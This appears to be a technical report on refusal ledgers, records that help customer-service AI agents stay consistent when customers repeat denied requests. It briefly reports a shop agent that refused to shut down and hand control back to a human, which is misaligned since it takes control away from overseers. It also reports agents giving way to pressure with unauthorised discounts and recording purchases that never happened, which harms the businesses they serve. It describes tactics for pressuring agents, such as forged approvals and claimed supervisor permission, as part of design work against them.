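# Refusal ledgers: showing a language-model agent a structured record of the requests it has already denied

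## Why agents give way after refusing, and what a refusal ledger is

A refusal ledger is a structured record of the requests that an AI agent has denied in a conversation, with the reason for each denial. Software keeps the record outside the transcript and shows it to the agent's language model on every turn. The ledger is meant to keep the agent consistent. An agent that denied a request for a good reason should deny it again when the customer repeats it, but grant it once the reason no longer applies. The idea borrows from dialogue state tracking, the older practice of giving a conversational system an explicit summary of the conversation's current state. It applies most naturally to customer service, where agents work under written rules and customers have a strong incentive to repeat a denied request.

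### How an agent reaches a decision

A tool-using agent consists of a language model and a loop of ordinary software around it. The model only reads and produces text, and the software runs the tools it requests (operations such as looking up a booking or issuing a refund). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. Customer-service agents run on much the same loop. Their standing instructions, the system prompt, contain the company's policy on which tickets an agent may cancel, which orders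 a customer may return and where a refund must go.

When the user writes again, the software resends everything, with the new message at the end. Bolin explains that Codex keeps each request stateless, so the server carries no conversation over from one request to the next. The model therefore has its earlier decisions only as text in the prompt, and it works out the next step from that text. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about customer-service agents, which have to reconstruct the state of the case from the prompt each time they act.

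An earlier "no" is only one more passage in that text, and it carries little weight. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order as system, developer, user, assistant. The agent's refusal is an assistant message, so it ranks just below the customer's next demand, which is a user message. The company's policy normally outranks both, so a model that reapplies it to the facts will reach the right answer again, but it has to do this on every turn.

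Long conversations add another difficulty because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every message and tool result makes the prompt longer. When a Codex conversation passes a set size, the software replaces the history with a shorter version, which may leave out a refusal or the reason for it.

### A customer who will not accept "no"

In τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. Uddin and colleagues publish the full record of one run of its airline task 28. On 11 May 2024 the customer, Amelia Rossi, bought a $124 basic-economy ticket from Miami to Phoenix via Las Vegas, without travel insurance. The airline's policy allows an agent to cancel a ticket below business class only within 24 hours of booking, if the passenger has insurance, or if the airline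 has cancelled a flight. Rossi meets none of these conditions.

In her first message, she asks the agent to cancel the booking and refund her card, and she won't accept "no". If the airline cannot pay cash, she wants a voucher for the full value, then half, then at least 10% with the fees waived. If the agent cannot do this now, she wants a supervisor. The agent declines to cancel. In her second message, she tells it to keep the case open and either add trip insurance retroactively and then cancel, or pass her to a human. In either case, she wants the exact policy wording. The agent replies that it can neither add the insurance nor cancel the ticket, and transfers her to a supervisor. The benchmark scores the run as a success because the correct outcome leaves the airline's records unchanged, so either a 10% voucher or a full refund would have failed.

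Her demand for retroactive insurance is a renewed request, meaning one that asks again for something the agent has already denied, whether or not anything has changed. It is clever because it addresses the reason for the refusal. Insurance would have made the ticket cancellable, and she offers to supply it. An agent that registers only "insured bookings qualify" could easily comply. But she has no reopening condition, which is a fact, permission or rule change that would make the denied request worth deciding again. Insurance bought after the trouble has begun does not qualify, but if the airline cancelled her flight of 16 May, that would, and the right answer would change from no to yes.

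Rossi's exchange lasted only a few turns, so all of it was still in the model's view. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation when an agent gives way in a conversation like this one. Agents do give way. Among the failed airline runs that Uddin and colleagues examined, unauthorised actions often followed pushback, and the agent agreed to a flight change or a cabin downgrade that the policy forbids.

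### The shop that went back to discounts

In a case outside the simulator, an agent gave way over days instead of minutes. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's first report on the trial, customers talked the agent into providing numerous discount codes, and other people then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced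 a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent went back on a general resolution here; the report does not describe a customer who got a code after being refused one. The report leaves two explanations open. The first is that the agent forgot. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so the agent relied on its own notes, and the resolution may never have been recorded there. Anthropic counts learning and memory among the trial's substantial problems. The second is that the agent had the resolution in its context and gave way anyway. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant requests. A ledger would fix the forgetting, but if the agent was too eager to please, the ledger would only add more text to its context, with an unknown effect on its decisions.

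The second phase suggests that eagerness was a large part of the trouble. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes how the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, gained software for tracking customers and orders, and acquired a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The executive agent turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so much of the generosity had shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits. Anthropic writes that better prompts eventually curbed the unwise discounts, though by then the staff had also begun to tire of asking.

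More recent reports are more positive. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs and therefore an interested party, said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. In a separate trial, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break a later agent. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a request that came with a forged letter of approval on hotel letterhead. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, which is much less clearly justified. While handling dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases that had not happened. Such errors are a risk for any scheme that relies on an agent's own records.

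### How far adherence falls under pressure

In *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) measured how often six models broke company rules. They wrote 300 company policies for 30 industries with the help of a language model, and tested the models on 1,100 of the rules in them. The models broke the rule in 0.2% to 3.9% of cases when a single message asked outright for something forbidden, and in 0.1% to 7.9% when the forbidden request followed a few permitted ones. When an automated adversary worked towards a violation over up to seven turns, they broke it in 25.1% to 84.4% of cases.

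That last range is not directly comparable, because it counts a rule as broken if any one of five attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and every rule equally hard, 25.1% over five attempts would mean about 6% per attempt, and 84.4% about 31%. The gap is still large, but smaller than in the headline figures. A language model judged the results, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators on a small sample. The six models belong to the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 generations, which have since been superseded, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current agents.

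The middle condition is the most relevant to a refusal ledger, because in five of the six models a few extra turns did not raise the failure rate, whereas sustained pressure did. The conversations were short, so this does not rule out forgetting in longer ones. Varshney and colleagues measured adherence to a policy over several turns, and their adversarial test did not require a model to refuse first and give way later, so applying their results to broken refusals is an inference.

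### What a refusal ledger is

In Rossi's case, the ledger would gain an entry at the first refusal. Each entry covers one denied request, and in plain words this one might read: "Cancel booking SI5UKW with a refund. Denied because the ticket is basic economy, more than 24 hours old and uninsured, and the airline has not cancelled any flight. Reconsider if the airline cancels a flight." When her second message arrives, the software puts the entry into the prompt beside it. The model then doesn't have to find the earlier answer or work out the reason for it, and only has to decide whether anything in the new message removes one of the reasons.

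A refusal ledger is different from a record of facts, though people can easily confuse the two. LedgerAgent, the system that Uddin and colleagues built, keeps a record of facts. It stores what the tools return, such as cabin class, booking date and insurance status, and shows it to the model on each turn, but it stores no denials. After refusing Rossi's first request, the agent looked up the booking again, and the stored facts had not changed. A model can reach the right answer from those facts, but it can't tell from them that Rossi has already been given one. A refusal ledger keeps that earlier answer, which could be wrong because it is a judgement about the facts in the airline's database.

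Companies keep audit logs so that managers, regulators or a court can establish afterwards what a system did. These logs mainly need to be complete, and the model normally never sees them. A refusal ledger is written for the agent to read and is meant to influence its next reply, so it has to be short enough to fit in every prompt. The same refusal may well go into both.

A policy gate is code that checks a proposed action against rules before the software carries it out. It can block a forbidden cancellation even when the model attempts one, whereas a ledger can't, because the model can read the entry and cancel the ticket anyway. But a gate of this kind checks only actions. If the agent promised Rossi a voucher in words and called no tool, the gate would have nothing to block. The rules that Varshney and colleagues tested all concern what an assistant writes, and their assistants had no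 tools. A record in the prompt might help enforce rules like these, which such a gate cannot.

### Steadier judgement, or only more refusal

Average success rates don't show how consistent an agent is, so researchers also report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all of k independent trials. If trials are independent and tasks are equally hard, an agent with a 70% chance of success on each trial will get four in a row right only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). In the airline tests by Uddin and colleagues, a standard agent running on the model Kimi K2.5 scored 69.0% on pass^1 and 44.0% on pass^4, compared with the 23% or so that this calculation predicts, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the agent's failures cluster on certain ones. It still failed at least once in four tries on more than half of the tasks, and a customer who can close the chat and start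 again may need only one failure.

An agent that refused everything would be consistent on a task like Rossi's, since it would leave her booking untouched in every trial, but it would also be useless. There is some reason to worry that present agents do too little. Uddin and colleagues analysed failed runs across four service domains and found that the most common fault, at 70.3% of failures, was not taking an action the agent should have taken. Often the agent had stopped, or transferred the customer to a human, at the first complication. Unauthorised actions made up part of a remaining 9.3%. These agents already had a record of facts and, in most domains, a policy gate, but none had a list of its own denials in view.

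Such a list could also make an agent refuse too often. A model that sees three denials at the top of every prompt may treat them as a pattern to continue and deny a fourth request that it should grant. This report calls that effect hardening, meaning that the agent becomes less willing to grant a renewed request that has become legitimate. If the airline cancels Rossi's flight the next morning, for example, the agent has to cancel the ticket even though the ledger still shows two refusals. A test of whether a ledger improves an agent's judgement or only makes it refuse more needs cases like this one as much as cases where the customer keeps pushing. No published experiment appears to have tested a refusal ledger directly. The closest evidence comes from records of facts, constraints and a model's own earlier positions.

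## What dialogue state tracking offers, and what it leaves out

*The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) describes dialogue state tracking as correctly inferring the state of a conversation, such as the user's goal, from the whole dialogue so far. The field has produced formats, update rules and scores that the designer of a refusal ledger can reuse. But nearly all of this work tracks what the user wants, while a denial is a decision by the system. The ledger's designer therefore has to settle who may change a denial, a question that hardly arises for a user's own wishes.

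### Slots, values and updates

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a customer with a defined job, such as finding a hotel. Its designers list the attributes a customer can specify, called slots, and the values each slot can take. For example, the slot "price range" can take the value "cheap". The dialogue state consists of the slots the customer has filled so far and their current values.

Sun, Huang and Moradshahi (2021), in *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems*, give a short example. A customer asks for a moderately priced hotel, and the agent asks about location and star rating. The customer wants to be near Kowloon Bay and will accept any number of stars. The agent finds nothing there and offers to look elsewhere. The customer agrees, asks for something cheaper as well, and gets an offer of a room at 684 Hong Kong dollars a night.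 To turn the search into a booking, suppose that the customer then asks for three nights with the deposit waived, and that the agent books the room but refuses to waive the deposit. If the system has slots for the length of stay and the deposit, its state develops like this:

| Slot | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | moderate | moderate | cheap | cheap |
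| Location | | Kowloon Bay | any | any |
| Star rating | | any | any | any |
| Nights | | | | 3 |
| Deposit | | | | waived |

The bottom row is correct as a record of what the customer wants. The refusal doesn't appear anywhere.

A tracker computes each new state from three inputs:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here sₜ₋₁ is the previous state, uₜ is the customer's new message, and aₜ₋₁ is the system's last dialogue act, a label for what its last message did, such as asking for a location. The tracker needs the last act because customers often reply to it without repeating it. In turn 3 the customer only says "OK", and the location changes because the agent had just offered to look elsewhere. Sun and colleagues print the state for that turn in English and Chinese, but only the Chinese version keeps Kowloon Bay. On a small set of dialogues like this, their model got 40.7% of its outputs exactly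 right when given the state and the customer's latest message, and 79.4% when also given the agent's previous act. They held out only six such dialogues for validation, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction makes sense.

The function f can be very simple. In *YARBUS* (2015), a rule-based tracker, a slot keeps its value if the customer doesn't mention the slot, repeats the value or rules out a different one. The tracker clears the value if the customer rejects it and switches to a new value if the customer names one, in both cases requiring nothing more than the customer's statement.

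### Keeping several guesses at once

Early trackers worked on speech, and often misheard it. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put word error rates at 15% to 30% in many real settings. A system that commits to one reading of each message will therefore often be wrong. The approach they review uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of decision-making in which the true state is hidden and each new state depends only on the one before it and the action taken. The system assigns a probability to every possible state, and the full set of probabilities is its belief state. After each turn it updates them:

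b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The terms are easiest to follow from the right:

- b(s) is the old probability that the conversation was in state s.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it moved from s to s′ after the system's action a, for example because the customer had a change of mind. The sum Σₛ adds up all the ways of arriving at s′.
- P(o′ | s′, a) is the chance of observing o′, the speech recogniser's latest output, if s′ is the true state.
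- η is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. It equals one divided by the overall probability of o′ given the old beliefs and the action.
- b′(s′) is the resulting probability of s′.

Suppose a customer wants either a cheap or a moderate hotel, the system initially assigns each a probability of 50%, and the recogniser identifies the right word 80% of the time. If the customer repeats the request and the recogniser outputs "cheap" each time, the probability of "cheap" rises to 80% after the first request, about 94% after the second and about 98% after the third, provided that the errors are independent and the customer's goal stays the same. Young and colleagues count this increase as an advantage of the method, and it is one when there is doubt about what the customer said. But when a customer asks three times for a refund, the repetition makes it clearer that they want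 one without showing whether they are entitled to it.

Exact updating is impractical for real systems. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion possible states, so designers kept a shortlist of likely states or tracked parts of the state separately. Most later trackers kept only the single best value for each slot, as in the hotel table. Typed messages also avoided speech-recognition errors.

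A refusal ledger can also use this simpler form, because the system has the exact text of its own replies. Some replies are still ambiguous, since "I can't do that right now" might be a denial or a delay, but keeping a probability for every possible history of denials would be excessive.

### From bus timetables to language models

The Dialog State Tracking Challenges gave researchers common data and scores. The first used calls to a bus information line, and the next two used searches for restaurants in Cambridge. According to Williams and colleagues, the series helped move the field from generative to discriminative models. A generative tracker, like the belief update, models how a customer's goal produces the words the system hears, while a discriminative tracker learns to predict the state directly from the conversation.

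The next large dataset was *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 10,438 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and four other subjects. One crowd worker played a tourist and another played a clerk. The clerk entered the tourist's requirements in a web form, which kept its contents from turn to turn and searched a database. The form's contents became the labels for the dialogue state. Many of these labels were wrong. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) notes that version 2.2 corrected the state in 17.3% of turns.

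Neural networks trained on such data first chose values from fixed lists and later generated them as text. Pretrained language models then combined tracking with choosing actions and writing replies. A current agent can skip the explicit state and act directly on the transcript. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested how this affects performance. They ran five open models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 simulated MultiWOZ tasks each, and counted how often the resulting database search exactly matched the correct one.

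The models got 31.8% of searches right when they acted directly on the transcript. When Dokme and Heck prompted the same models to write out the full state first, the figure rose to 35.3%, or 39.3% with ten worked examples in the prompt. A separate tracker with only 60 million parameters, trained for the task, reached 54.9%. The best result, 62.1%, came from a small controller that changed the model's own search only when there was good evidence for an edit. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

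Rebuilding the state also introduced errors. Of the searches that a model had already got right on its own, the prompted tracker left only about half correct, the trained tracker about 65%, and the cautious controller 96.5%. Dokme and Heck tested customers' requirements rather than refusals, so it is an inference, though a worrying one, that a badly written ledger could mislead an agent that would otherwise have handled a renewed request correctly.

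Their other experiments show why an explicit record might still be worth having. When a customer changes a requirement, the old value stays in the transcript and continues to affect the model. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models in this part of the study depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference. Dokme and Heck also hid the old mention in cases where a model had searched with an outdated value. This repaired 17 of 28 errors in a Qwen model and 47 of 121 in a Llama model, while hiding unrelated text repaired only 7% to 11%. In the repaired cases, the models had the current value but acted on the outdated one. An old refusal, or an old demand, could plausibly have the same effect after circumstances change.

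### Scoring a tracker, and how errors build up

The standard score for trackers is joint goal accuracy, which *ESAinsTOD* (2026) defines as the share of user turns in which every slot and value in the predicted state matches the correct state exactly. If a tracker gets the price and star rating right in turn 3 of the hotel example but keeps Kowloon Bay as the location, the whole turn counts as wrong. This is stricter than measuring accuracy on individual slots. The first tracker that Budzianowski and colleagues tested on MultiWOZ's restaurant conversations had an overall accuracy of 89.7% but a joint goal accuracy of 80.9%.

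Because each state builds on the last, small error rates add up. If a tracker updates the state correctly 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of ten correct updates in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one ten-turn dialogue in four contains an error. If nobody corrects the errors, joint goal accuracy averages about 85% over the ten turns. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations, so more dialogues would be error-free than this calculation predicts. Some evaluations, including that of Sun and colleagues, avoid the problem by giving the tracker the correct history at every turn. This measures single updates well but doesn't show how far a live system drifts.

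Customers help limit drift in ordinary state tracking. Someone who asked for a cheap hotel and gets an expensive one will usually complain, and the tracker can recover. Customers would likewise have good reason to object if a refusal ledger listed a denial the agent never made, but a customer who wanted another chance would have reason to keep quiet if the ledger omitted a real one. A good test of a ledger would therefore count missing and invented entries separately, which joint goal accuracy does not do.

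### The customer's wishes and the agent's denials

MultiWOZ does have labels for when the system says no. Budzianowski and colleagues include "not found" and "decline booking" among their dialogue acts, and *The Behavior Gap* (2025), which uses version 2.2, lists the same pair as "nooffer" and "nobook". But these labels describe what the system said in a single turn and are separate from the dialogue state, which *MultiWOZ-DF* (2022) describes as a stand-in for the agent's belief about what the user wants at that point. A tracker may use the latest act to interpret the next message, but the state keeps no record of that act for later turns.

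These acts also differ from most refusals in customer service. The clerk typically uses them to say that nothing suitable is available, whereas the airline could technically refund Amelia Rossi, the customer with the basic-economy ticket, but its policy forbids it. Budzianowski and colleagues also sometimes gave the tourists in MultiWOZ requirements that nothing in the database could meet, along with alternatives to try once the clerk said so. In one set of instructions, a tourist who can't find an Australasian restaurant should ask for a British one. A tracker trained on these conversations probably has few examples of customers who press a denied request the way Rossi does.

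Designers can include the system's own decisions in the state. In the POMDP version that Young and colleagues describe, the state has components for the user's goal and the dialogue history. *Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialogue Management* (2019) suggests using the history component to record, for example, whether the system has already recommended an item. Sun and colleagues also propose keeping the agent's earlier acts in the state, to help with messages such as "please reserve it" when the agent recommended the restaurant several turns ago. A record of denials would be a natural extension of either proposal.

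The harder problem is deciding who may change the record. *MACS* (Huang, Beygi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that stores a customer's budget, excluded brands and required features until the customer revises them. A new budget replaces the old one, and a customer who has ruled out HP laptops can bring them back by writing "actually HP is fine". In tests of such reversals, the agent scored 100%, while two systems that relied on prompts alone scored 20% and 0%. The whole multi-turn benchmark has only ten scenarios. Still, the design suits its purpose, because the customer imposed the exclusion and is entitled to lift it.

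The same rule would make a refusal ledger worthless, because Rossi could remove the airline's denial by writing "actually, a refund is fine". A cleverer customer might claim that a supervisor has approved the refund. A conventional tracker could fairly record both messages as statements of what the customer wants or says. The ledger has to record such a claim separately from the decision, so that the denial stands while the agent checks the claim. If the claim turns out to be true, the agent should act on it, but the customer must not be able to mark it as true.

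State tracking has had little reason to develop rules like this. As *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) points out, MultiWOZ contains only conversations with a single user, and that user is the authority on their own goal. When an agent refuses a request, the customer and the company often want the record to contain different things.

### When a speaker may take something back

Philosophers of argument have studied records of a speaker's own positions since at least Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970). Hamblin gives each participant in a dialogue a commitment store, a list of the statements the participant has taken on during the conversation. A participant can be committed to a statement without believing it, so the idea is easy to apply to a language model. An agent that tells a customer "this ticket doesn't qualify for a refund" has taken that position whatever is going on inside the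 model.

Hamblin then sets out rules for how each kind of utterance changes the stores. In one of his systems, a statement enters both the speaker's store and the hearer's, unless the hearer objects. Speakers can remove a statement from their own store by declaring that they are no longer committed to it. Either rule would cause trouble in customer service. If Rossi wrote that the agent had already agreed to accept late insurance, and the agent moved on without correcting her, it would be committed to her version. And an agent that could drop a denial just by announcing the change could give in whenever a customer complained loudly enough.

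In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe argue that the right rule for withdrawing commitments depends on the type of conversation. In what they call a permissive persuasion dialogue, participants may retract commitments, but the other side can challenge a retraction that doesn't fit with what the speaker still maintains. In a rigorous persuasion dialogue, participants can't take back a concession. There is a good case for limiting retraction without banning it, so that speakers can be held to what they say but don't have to go on defending their mistakes.

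For a refusal ledger, the sensible middle course is to let the agent withdraw a denial when the reason for it no longer holds. Each entry therefore needs to include the reason as well as the verdict. Withdrawing one denial can also affect others made for the same reason. If the agent refused two requests because a booking appeared to have no insurance, and then discovers that it was insured, it has to reconsider both.

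But the comparison with persuasion is limited. Walton and Krabbe's participants argue for themselves and can change their minds when they hear a better argument, whereas a customer-service agent speaks for a company and usually can't change its policy, however good the customer's case against it. If a customer persuades the agent that it misread the rule or has the wrong facts, the agent should correct itself. If the customer persuades it that the rule is unfair, the most it can properly do is pass the complaint to someone with the authority to make an exception.

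A refusal ledger can therefore take its format from state tracking and its rules for withdrawal from commitment theory. The format is a set of named fields. Software updates their values after every turn, and a tester can compare them with a correct version. Under commitment theory, each denial is the agent's own position, which the customer can challenge but not delete. In Rossi's case, the software would match her demand for retroactive insurance to the existing entry for the cancelled-ticket request. The agent could check what her message says, but the denial would stay in place.

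## What an entry should record

A bare note that the agent refused to cancel Amelia Rossi's booking would preserve the verdict but not the grounds for it, so it would be little help when she asked again. A full entry for her first refusal could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | D1 |
| Request | Action: cancel and refund to card. Object: booking SI5UKW. Amount: $124 |
| Kind of refusal | The rule forbids it |
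| Rule | Agents may cancel a ticket below business class only within 24 hours of booking, if the passenger has insurance, or if the airline has cancelled a flight |
| Facts and sources | Basic economy, booked on 11 May 2024, no insurance (booking record); no flight cancelled by the airline (flight status). The denial depends on all four |
| Decided by | The agent |
| Turn | Customer's first message |
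| Scope | Any cancellation of this booking with a full or partial refund. Vouchers and other bookings need separate decisions |
| Reopening condition | The airline cancels a flight on this booking, its records prove wrong about one of the facts above, the rule changes, or someone with authority approves an exception |
| Status | In force. The customer asked again in her second message and offered to buy insurance, which is not new grounds |

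The booking details come from the benchmark run, while the identifier, wording and flight-status source are illustrative. No published experiment appears to have compared entries with and without particular fields, so the argument for including each field is based on what would go wrong without it.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

An entry should record the request in a normalised form, with the same action, object and amount however the customer phrases it. Rossi might next ask the agent to undo the purchase, or to put $124 back on her card, and software that compared only the wording would treat either as a new request. The amount matters when a customer bargains. Rossi proposed vouchers of three sizes, and without the amounts, an entry would not show whether the agent had refused all of them or only the largest.

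Without the rule, the model can't judge which of the recorded facts matter. Recording the rule also helps the agent answer Rossi's demand for the exact policy wording. A live system should store a version number too, so that if the airline changes its policy, the software can find every denial made under the old version. *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) proposes that agents selling through company websites use a store that records a source, a validity period and a version for each price, offer and eligibility rule.

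An entry should record the source of each fact, because some facts come from the company's database and others from the person who wants the refund. If Rossi claims that the airline has cancelled her flight, an entry that lists the claim beside her insurance status, with no source for either, makes the claim look as reliable as the booking record. Facts can also go out of date during a conversation. In the telecom tasks that Uddin and colleagues used, customers can change the state of the system themselves, so what the agent looked up before refusing may no longer be true a few turns later.

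The turn number of a refusal helps the model separate new information from old. A cancellation notice that arrives after the refusal is a reason to reconsider the request. If Rossi sent the notice before the refusal, the agent either took it into account or overlooked it, and the model can use the turn number to find the passage that would show which.

An entry should record who refused the request, because the agent might later reconsider the refusal. The agent can correct its own misreading of a policy, but it shouldn't overrule a supervisor who considered the case and said no. If the entry leaves out who decided, the agent might reverse someone else's decision or treat its own mistake as binding.

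If an entry doesn't state its scope, the model can read the denial too broadly or too narrowly. If it reads D1 as "no cancellations for this customer", it may refuse to cancel another of her bookings that is insured. If it reads D1 as "no refund of $124", it may treat a request for $62 as new. The vouchers are outside the scope because a rule about cancelling tickets doesn't settle whether the airline owes a passenger compensation.

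An entry should include a reopening condition, which states what would justify a different answer. Otherwise, the agent has to work that out while the customer is pressing for one. The condition should be something the agent can check, such as a cancelled flight in the airline's records. "Reconsider if circumstances change" is too loose, because almost any new story would meet it.

The status shows whether the denial is still in force. Without a status, an entry still looks like a denial in force after the agent has granted the request. Deleting the entry avoids that problem but removes the explanation of why the answer changed.

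### Different refusals need different remedies

"I can't do that" covers at least five situations, each with its own remedy. The examples below are variations on Rossi's case.

| Kind of refusal | Example | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule forbids it | The ticket is uninsured and the airline has cancelled no flight | A change in the relevant facts, a change in the rule, or an authorised exception |
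| Evidence is missing | Rossi says that the airline cancelled her flight, but the agent can't confirm it | Confirmation from a source the airline trusts |
| The asker lacks authority | A friend asks to cancel Rossi's booking | Permission from Rossi, checked by the airline |
| The agent lacks the tool | Rossi is owed a refund, but the agent has no means of issuing one | A transfer to someone who can issue it |
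| A tool failed for the moment | The refund service times out | Another attempt |

In the benchmark run, the agent told Rossi that it could not add insurance to her booking. That could mean that the policy forbids it or that the agent has no tool for it. If the policy forbids it, a transfer to a colleague helps only if the colleague can make exceptions, but if the agent just lacks the tool, the customer needs a transfer.

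*Action System Refusal Layer v1* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but it is a short, unsigned design note that reports no tests, so it counts as a suggestion rather than evidence. It proposes separate fields for missing evidence, missing authority and requests outside the system's validated scope, along with a route for review and a condition for reopening. It warns against merging evidence with authority, since a system may have enough of one and none of the other. This is good advice for a ledger. If the friend who wants to cancel Rossi's booking sends proof that the airline has cancelled the flight, the proof is relevant but doesn't give the friend permission to act for her. When a request lacks both evidence and authority, the entry should list both.

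A ledger needs to record temporary failures separately from refusals, because the agent's reply to the customer may sound identical in both cases. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a log format with one type of record for denials and another for errors, which it defines as system failures rather than policy decisions. Suppose the airline has cancelled Rossi's flight and the agent tries to refund her, but the refund service times out. The agent writes that it is unable to process the refund, and the software records a denial. When Rossi asks again, nothing about her booking has changed, so the model finds no new grounds and refuses. She is entitled to the money, but her second request now looks like the pressure that the ledger is supposed to help the agent resist.

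Recording a service failure as a standing denial could leave the failure rate much higher than retrying would. If the refund service fails 5% of the time and failures are independent, a single retry cuts the failure rate to 0.25% (0.05²). If every first failure becomes a standing denial, the rate stays at 5%, 20 times as high. In a real outage failures come together, so an immediate retry would help less than this and a later one would help more.

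A policy gate blocks a forbidden action by returning a message to the model, and that message can look much like an error from a broken tool. If the software records the block as a temporary failure, the agent may keep attempting the action and encourage the customer to try again later.

### Why the reasons belong in the record

In the 1970s, AI researchers were building programs that had to make assumptions to proceed. When an assumption proved false, the program needed to withdraw every conclusion that depended on it and keep the rest. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a component that does this, called a truth maintenance system. It stores each conclusion with its justifications and withdraws the conclusion when none of them is valid any longer.

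Doyle calls a belief "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" if it has none. A justification can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out. Rossi's denial fits this form closely:

- These must be in: the ticket is below business class; she booked it more than 24 hours ago.
- These must be out: the ticket is insured; the airline has cancelled a flight.

If the airline cancels her flight of 16 May, the last belief moves from out to in, so the justification fails and the denial goes out. The beliefs that must be out are therefore the most obvious source of conditions for reopening a request, and a designer can often take these conditions directly from the exceptions in the company's policy.

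Doyle distinguishes "out" from "false". The belief that the airline has cancelled a flight is out while the agent has no reason to hold it, so the denial rests partly on missing information that the agent may later find. When the denial itself is out, the agent no longer has a reason to refuse, but it hasn't yet established that it should pay. Another rule might still limit where the refund can go. The status field therefore needs a value such as "open for decision" between "denied" and "granted".

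When a denial rests on two facts and one of them changes, the result depends on how the facts combine. A later design by de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, makes this explicit by labelling each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. Leaving aside the cabin and the booking date, let U stand for "the ticket is uninsured" and N for "the airline has cancelled no flight". Rossi's denial needs both, so its label contains one set with two members:

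{{U, N}}

Now suppose that a friend of hers makes the same request. The friend is not the passenger (F), which is enough for a refusal on its own, so this denial has a second set in its label:

{{U, N}, {F}}

If the airline cancels the flight, N no longer holds, and the system removes every set that contains it. Rossi's label is then empty, and her denial lapses. The friend's label still contains {F}, so the agent should keep refusing until Rossi gives permission. A plain list of reasons such as "uninsured, no cancelled flight, not the passenger" would not show this difference, so entry D1 specifies that the denial depends on all four facts together.

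De Kleer also requires labels to be minimal, meaning that no set may include assumptions the conclusion doesn't need. The $124 fare belongs in the request field of D1 but not among the facts. If it were listed as a fact, correcting the fare would seem to remove one of the grounds for the denial, even though the rule doesn't depend on price.

Truth maintenance systems also record failed combinations. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, Doyle's system stores the set as a "nogood". De Kleer illustrates the benefit with a puzzle in which x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. Each value requires a lengthy calculation, the results for x and y must differ, and so must the results for y and z. A program that tries all eight combinations from scratch does 24 calculations. One that works through them in order, and keeps the results for x and y while it changes z, does 14, of which de Kleer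 counts eight as easily avoidable. Some of the waste comes from retrying x = 0 and y = 0 with a different z, although that pair fails whatever z is. A program that has stored the pair as a nogood can skip this.

A denial is a similar kind of record. The airline's policy rules out cancelling a basic-economy ticket only when the ticket is uninsured, was booked more than 24 hours ago and is unaffected by a cancelled flight. De Kleer criticises earlier systems for abandoning one of two conflicting assumptions entirely, when each could still be useful without the other. An entry that contained only "cancellation denied" could lead to a similar mistake, because it would seem to rule out cancellation in circumstances the agent never considered.

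Doyle's system keeps a nogood even after resolving the contradiction, and keeping lapsed entries could be useful in a ledger too. If the airline cancelled Rossi's flight and then restored it before she claimed a refund, the original combination would hold again. If the software had marked the entry as lapsed instead of deleting it, the agent could reuse its earlier answer without working through the case again.

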